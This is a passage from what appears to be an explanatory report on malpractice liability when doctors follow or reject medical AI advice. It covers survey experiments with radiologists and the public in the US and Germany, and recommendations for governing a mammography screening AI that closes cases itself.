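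The second experiment suggests that radiologists could reduce the risk by reading a scan both before and after seeing the AI's result. Of 282 participants, nearly 75% thought that a radiologist who read a flagged brain scan once had failed in their duty, compared with 53% for one who read it twice in this way. Radiologists can only partly copy this arrangement when the AI closes some cases itself, because they already know that the AI did not clear the cases referred to them. It is also unknown whether two readings would protect a radiologist when the AI had missed the abnormality too (AJMC, 2026).

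In Germany, judges rather than juries decide these cases, and they rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) therefore included 248 German doctors as well as members of the public in both countries. Participants read about a cancer patient harmed by a chemotherapy dose and rated from 1 to 7 how reasonable the doctor's decision to accept or reject an AI's advice was.

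When the AI recommended standard care, American participants rated doctors who accepted its advice 5.45 on average and those who rejected it 4.74. German doctors' average ratings were 6.03 and 5.31. When the AI recommended non-standard care, all three groups gave similar ratings to doctors who accepted its advice and doctors who rejected it.

Where double reading is the standard, closing a case that no expert has read departs from it. The results suggest that people would not necessarily condemn a doctor for departing from the standard to follow an AI. They offer weaker support for a screening programme, because it would be defending a policy it applied to 60,000 women rather than one doctor's judgement about one patient. A German court would probably also ask its expert what the national guidelines allowed, so a programme that closed cases against those guidelines would have a weak defence.

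Since several organisations can cause or prevent a missed cancer, a programme should settle their duties before it lets the AI close any cases. Mackenzie and colleagues assign responsibility for the effects of equipment changes to AI suppliers, scanner manufacturers, screening units and medical physics services. With so many involved, each could assume that another was checking. A contract could require the manufacturer to announce every upgrade and name the person who must then stop the AI from closing cases. The programme should also store each closed mammogram with its score, the threshold and the software versions in use that day. Without those records, nobody could later work out why the AI closed a particular woman's case.
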